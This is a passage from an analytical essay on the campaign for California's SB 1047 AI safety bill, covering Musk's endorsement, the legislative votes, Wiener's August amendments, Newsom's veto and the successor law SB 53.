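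In *California's Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People*, an op-ed that TIME published the day after Musk's post, Hendrycks said that he had spoken with Musk about the bill some days before the post and explained why it mattered. Musk then asked to read the text, to make sure that it was fair and not open to abuse, and came out in support "the next day". For both times to be right, Musk must have asked for the text some days after they first spoke.

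The documentary maker also wrote that Musk supported the bill through his connection to Hendrycks, but did not say how he knew. He may have relied on Hendrycks or others in the campaign, so his account is not clearly independent. Musk did not mention Hendrycks in his post.

Hendrycks's connection to xAI is well documented. *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (Quach, 2024) had reported his role there in June. According to *Dan Hendrycks* (SCAI, 2025), a short biography, he became an adviser in 2023 for a symbolic $1 salary and no equity. The TIME byline gave only his position at the Center for AI Safety. In the article, he disclosed that the Action Fund was a co-sponsor of the bill, but not that he advised xAI, the company owned by Musk, whose judgement he was praising. He had no equity to protect, but readers should have known about the relationship.

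Hendrycks probably persuaded Musk to speak up when he did, but is less likely to have changed Musk's basic view. Musk had warned about AI for years and had given millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, another supporter of the bill. The endorsement also came from Hendrycks's private access to Musk through his work for xAI, not from the Action Fund's public campaign.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, collected reactions to Musk's support for it in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz joked that Musk had moved out of California and then supported a law that would hurt it. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, accused Musk of hypocrisy for evading federal car safety regulators and for hiring AI engineers while calling AI an existential threat. Bindu Reddy, another critic, asked why he would support a bill that would damage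 xAI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch thought Musk had read the bill, and Mowshowitz took Musk's hesitant wording as a sign of sincerity.

Casado's explanation is weak, because xAI was still in California and leaving would not have exempted it from the bill. Musk's feud with OpenAI is a more plausible commercial motive. He had co-founded the company and then sued it twice, and it opposed the bill. But the bill would have imposed the same duties on xAI. Axios noted that Musk had called for a six-month pause in AI development while his own AI projects continued, often with fewer safeguards than his rivals'. His record suggests that he believed AI was dangerous but did not always act on that belief.

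### Does early regulation protect an industry?

In the rest of his TIME op-ed, Hendrycks argued that the bill would be good for the AI industry. He said a single disaster could turn the public against a new technology for decades, so companies should welcome rules that make one less likely. He relied mainly on two historical examples.

One of Hendrycks's examples was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979. Regulators responded with much stricter standards, which made plants more expensive to run. Hendrycks wrote that the expansion of nuclear power stopped for the next 30 years. The United States used more coal, oil and gas instead.

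The example supports early regulation only if better rules would have prevented the accident, and Hendrycks admitted that it "remains uncertain" whether they could have. The industry was already regulated in 1979, when American reactors needed federal licences. Hendrycks also said that the cost of new regulation made nuclear power unattractive, which an opponent of SB 1047 could use to argue against early regulation. The example does support the narrower claim that governments may write harsher rules after a disaster than before one. Critch made a similar point when he described SB 1047 as preferable to the "crazy backlash laws" that might follow if it failed.

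Hendrycks's other example was social media. In 2010, 67% of American adults who used it thought its effect was mostly positive, while by 2024, he wrote, 64% of Americans viewed it negatively. The first figure includes only users, but opinion had clearly worsened. Yet the companies became some of the most valuable in the world under light regulation, so the example is a better argument for protecting the public than for protecting an industry. Social media's harms, such as bullying and misinformation, were also gradual and widespread, unlike the sudden catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed.

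Mowshowitz put the economic argument more simply, calling it an "externality problem", in which a company does not bear the full cost of its actions. If one developer causes a disaster, every developer loses public trust, so each has too little reason to spend money on prevention. A common rule can correct this, and companies that are already careful gain the most because their competitors can no longer save money by being careless.

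Aviation, which Hendrycks mentioned only briefly, fits this reasoning better than either of his main examples. Strict standards helped make flying very safe, and people buy tickets because they trust airlines not to crash. The experts' letter gave the reverse case, arguing that when regulators let Boeing regulate itself, the results were horrific for the public and the industry. But aviation regulators can learn from a long history of accidents, whereas nobody in 2024 had comparable evidence about which tests would prevent an AI catastrophe.

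## Did the campaign help the bill pass in August 2024?

By late August the supporters of SB 1047 had a favourable poll and the backing of several famous scientists and Elon Musk. It is harder to tell whether any of this changed a legislator's vote, though the dates show that some of it could not have.

### The three votes

The Senate first passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an online bill history. David Binder Research was still interviewing voters for the Action Fund that day, so the 77% figure cannot have influenced the result. The experts' letter and Musk's post came months later. Hinton and Bengio's endorsements in February may have helped, but the vote took place before most of the public campaign had begun.

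The Assembly voted on 28 August. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) and LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill* both reported 41 votes to 9, which was the count when the clerk closed the roll. Assembly members may add their votes afterwards if the outcome stays the same. The official record in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists 48 in favour and 16 against. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave 49 to 15, which is also 64 votes in total but with one more in favour and one fewer against.

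A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, so SB 1047 had exactly enough when the roll closed. According to a transcript published by the news organisation CalMatters, the presiding member called for votes eight times, compared with the usual three that afternoon. Steve Bennett, who presented the bill on Wiener's behalf, had just told his colleagues he believed it was "a close bill". The count of 41 may exaggerate how close the vote was, because a presiding member has little reason to wait once a bill has enough votes. Another bill that day had a count of 41–0 when the roll closed and finished at 62–0.

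Democrats cast 46 of the 48 votes for the bill. Seven Democrats voted against it, and seven more who voted on other bills that afternoon did not vote on this one. Wiener's office called the vote bipartisan because two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, supported the bill.

The next day the Senate voted to accept the Assembly's changes to the bill, a step called concurrence. The result is usually reported as 30–9, though Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Either way, opposition had grown from one senator to nine. That was a normal number for a contested bill. Bills on street design, aid for unemployed immigrants and housing also drew nine votes against in a session the same week, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Floor*.

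Support for SB 1047 therefore fell as the campaign for it grew. The campaign may still have prevented a larger loss of votes, because the bill's opponents were also much more active in August than in May.

### The reasons legislators gave

Five members spoke about the bill on the Assembly floor, all in favour. Nobody mentioned a poll, the experts' letter or Musk.

Their most common argument was that Congress would not act. Jim Wood compared AI with two health care problems. He said the federal government took five years to catch up with California on surprise medical bills, and that Congress still had not stopped drug companies from paying competitors to delay cheaper generics. Rick Chavez Zbur and Al Muratsuchi also said that California could not wait for Washington. Mathis talked about corporate responsibility and the danger of losing power or water systems.

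The scientists came up twice, but neither speaker named one. Bennett said that researchers supported the bill. Muratsuchi said he "did take notice" when one of the "godfathers of AI" called the technology a potential threat to all of humanity. He probably meant Hinton, whose warnings had made international news in 2023, before the bill existed. If so, Hinton's reputation helped the bill, but his statements for the campaign may not have.

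Bennett came closest to citing public opinion when he said "the public wants us to do something". He could have been thinking of the Binder poll, another poll or his own constituents.

The only direct evidence of contact with a sponsor came from Muratsuchi, who said he had met one of the three and asked whether the bill would drive AI developers out of California. He did not name the organisation or say whether its answer had persuaded him. Whichever sponsor it was, the meeting was ordinary lobbying and not part of the public campaign.

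Legislators used the campaign's arguments on the floor. Bennett called the bill "the lightest touch you could possibly come up with", and Zbur repeated the phrase. In his closing speech, Bennett answered the main objections much as the campaign's website had, saying that the bill did not apply to small startups and that developers already faced liability under existing law. He also oversimplified the bill, saying that companies would be held accountable only after "an actual catastrophe", when it also let the Attorney General act on an imminent threat. His claim that it required only "due diligence" left out the annual audits.

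Wood admitted that he knew very little about AI, and Muratsuchi said he did not fully understand it. Endorsements are most likely to help with legislators in that position, who have to rely on other people's judgement. But these legislators can also rely on the bill's author, their party's leaders and the committees that studied the bill.

One of those committees, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, had used scientists' warnings more directly. In June it quoted the 2023 statement on extinction that CAIS had organised, and named Hinton and Bengio among its signatories. It also quoted a 2023 open letter, signed by Russell and Musk, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It cited no poll in explaining why the state needed to act. It may not have known of the Binder poll, which the Los Angeles Times reported the day after the committee's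 hearing.

This is the clearest evidence that CAIS's public work shaped the legislature's reasoning, but CAIS did that work the year before the Action Fund's campaign.

Five short speeches are limited evidence, because few politicians would admit that a poll had decided their vote and most members did not speak at all. The sponsors' statements add little. In press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office on both August votes, Calvin said that a vast majority of Californians backed the bill and that it was "great to see lawmakers agree". This describes agreement between voters and legislators, but doesn't show that voters influenced the result. Another co-sponsor wrote in Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) that the bill responded to "widespread public concerns". Neither co-sponsor named a legislator whose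 mind the public had changed.

### The August amendments

Wiener's amendments of 15 August probably did more to get the bill through than the campaign did. He made them as the bill cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee, about two weeks before the legislature's deadline (THE Journal, *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, 2024). The Action Fund explained them to the public. Wiener dropped the perjury penalty, adopted the "reasonable care" standard and added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Calvin described two other large concessions in his overview on the campaign website. The bill no longer created a Frontier Model Division, the proposed state office for overseeing developers, and gave that office's most important duties to an existing agency. The state could also seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent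 risk to public safety.

Wiener also dropped a rule requiring developers and cloud providers to publish uniform prices, which had worried both startups and larger companies. Developers no longer had to specify their safety tests before training a model, only before releasing it.

Other changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions. The state would write binding rules for auditors, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could face penalties.

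*California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) presents the amendments as a retreat on Anthropic's advice. Wiener told Zeff that he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". But Anthropic was not the only influence. The August amendments also made three changes that Wiener had promised the Assembly privacy committee in June: they reworked the bill's enforcement, moved CalCompute to the state's universities and refined the exemption for publicly available information.

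Anthropic had objected to an earlier version because it would have let the Attorney General sue for negligence even if no disaster had occurred. After the amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, according to *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024). He remained worried about broad enforcement and extensive reporting requirements. He did not endorse the bill, but his statement made it harder to argue that no serious developer could work under it.

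The evidence that the amendments won votes is circumstantial too, since no speaker said they had changed his mind. But the amendments removed specific objections, and Bennett relied on one amendment when he answered the complaint about liability on the floor. He said developers had to make "reasonable efforts" and did not have to guarantee that nothing would go wrong, which he could not have said as confidently about the earlier wording.

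### Opponents, party and author

The bill passed despite strong opposition. OpenAI opposed it on 21 August, a week before the Assembly vote, arguing that Congress should regulate AI and that companies would leave California. Meta and several trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, also opposed it. Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Brice noted that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat in Congress and might have to run against her daughter for it.

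Wiener's standing and the large Democratic majority helped, but they did not guarantee that SB 1047 would pass. That same afternoon, the Assembly passed two of his other bills, one on health data by 66–0 and one on the companies that manage prescription drug benefits by 70–0. It also passed two AI bills by other senators with no votes against. One made it a crime to distribute sexually explicit deepfakes, and the other required large AI companies to label generated content. The Assembly was willing to pass Wiener's bills and to regulate AI, but SB 1047 faced far more resistance than these four bills.

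Organised labour is a weaker explanation. No speaker mentioned it in the debate, and the unions made their best-known appeals for the bill in September, after it had passed.

The bill passed with only a few votes to spare, so even a small effect could have mattered. The campaign may have reassured some wavering members by giving them respected supporters to cite and prepared answers. But no legislator is known to have voted for the bill because of the poll or an endorsement, whereas the amendments addressed complaints that opponents had been making for months.

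### The appeal to the governor

After 29 August only Newsom was left to persuade, and he had until the end of September to sign or veto the bill. On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged him to sign it. Some worked for companies that opposed the bill, so they took a professional risk that professors and voters did not. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and a large group of Hollywood artists also appealed to him, and supporters made more than 4,000 calls.

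This was the broadest part of the campaign and brought in people with no connection to effective altruism, but it came too late to explain the August votes.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a company used its system in a high-risk setting, but applied strict standards to even a large model's basic functions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

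His point about small models was reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the industry's main complaint. A law that covered small models would have applied to many more companies, including the startups that opponents said they wanted to protect. His point about high-risk settings resembled Andrew Ng's argument for regulating applications instead of the technology.

Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of large corporations. He said it left the companies building extremely powerful AI without binding restrictions, because their voluntary commitments were unenforceable. The three sponsors said in a joint statement that they were disappointed. The legislature did not try to override the veto, which would have required two-thirds of each house. In the Assembly, that meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received.

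### SB 53

Exactly a year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its sponsors were Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. The Action Fund was not a sponsor, although Calvin, its spokesman in 2024, had moved to Encode by then.

SB 53 kept several parts of SB 1047. Large developers must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The law also revived the plan for CalCompute. It left out the shutdown requirement, the annual outside audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed about ten times that for a first violation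 involving a model just over its cost threshold.

The new law still uses the threshold of 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom signed this law based on size after vetoing SB 1047 partly for that reason. The most likely explanation is that he minded the threshold less when the duties attached to it were lighter.

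Those involved have mostly credited SB 53 to the expert group that Newsom set up after the veto, co-led by Fei-Fei Li. Wiener's office said in July 2025 that he had based the expanded bill on the group's recommendations, and Newsom cited its report when he signed the law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and preferred its disclosure rules to the more prescriptive approach of 2024. In these accounts, none of them directly credited the 2024 campaign. But Newsom announced the group's work on the day he vetoed SB 1047, and he might not have done so if the legislature hadn't passed the bill.
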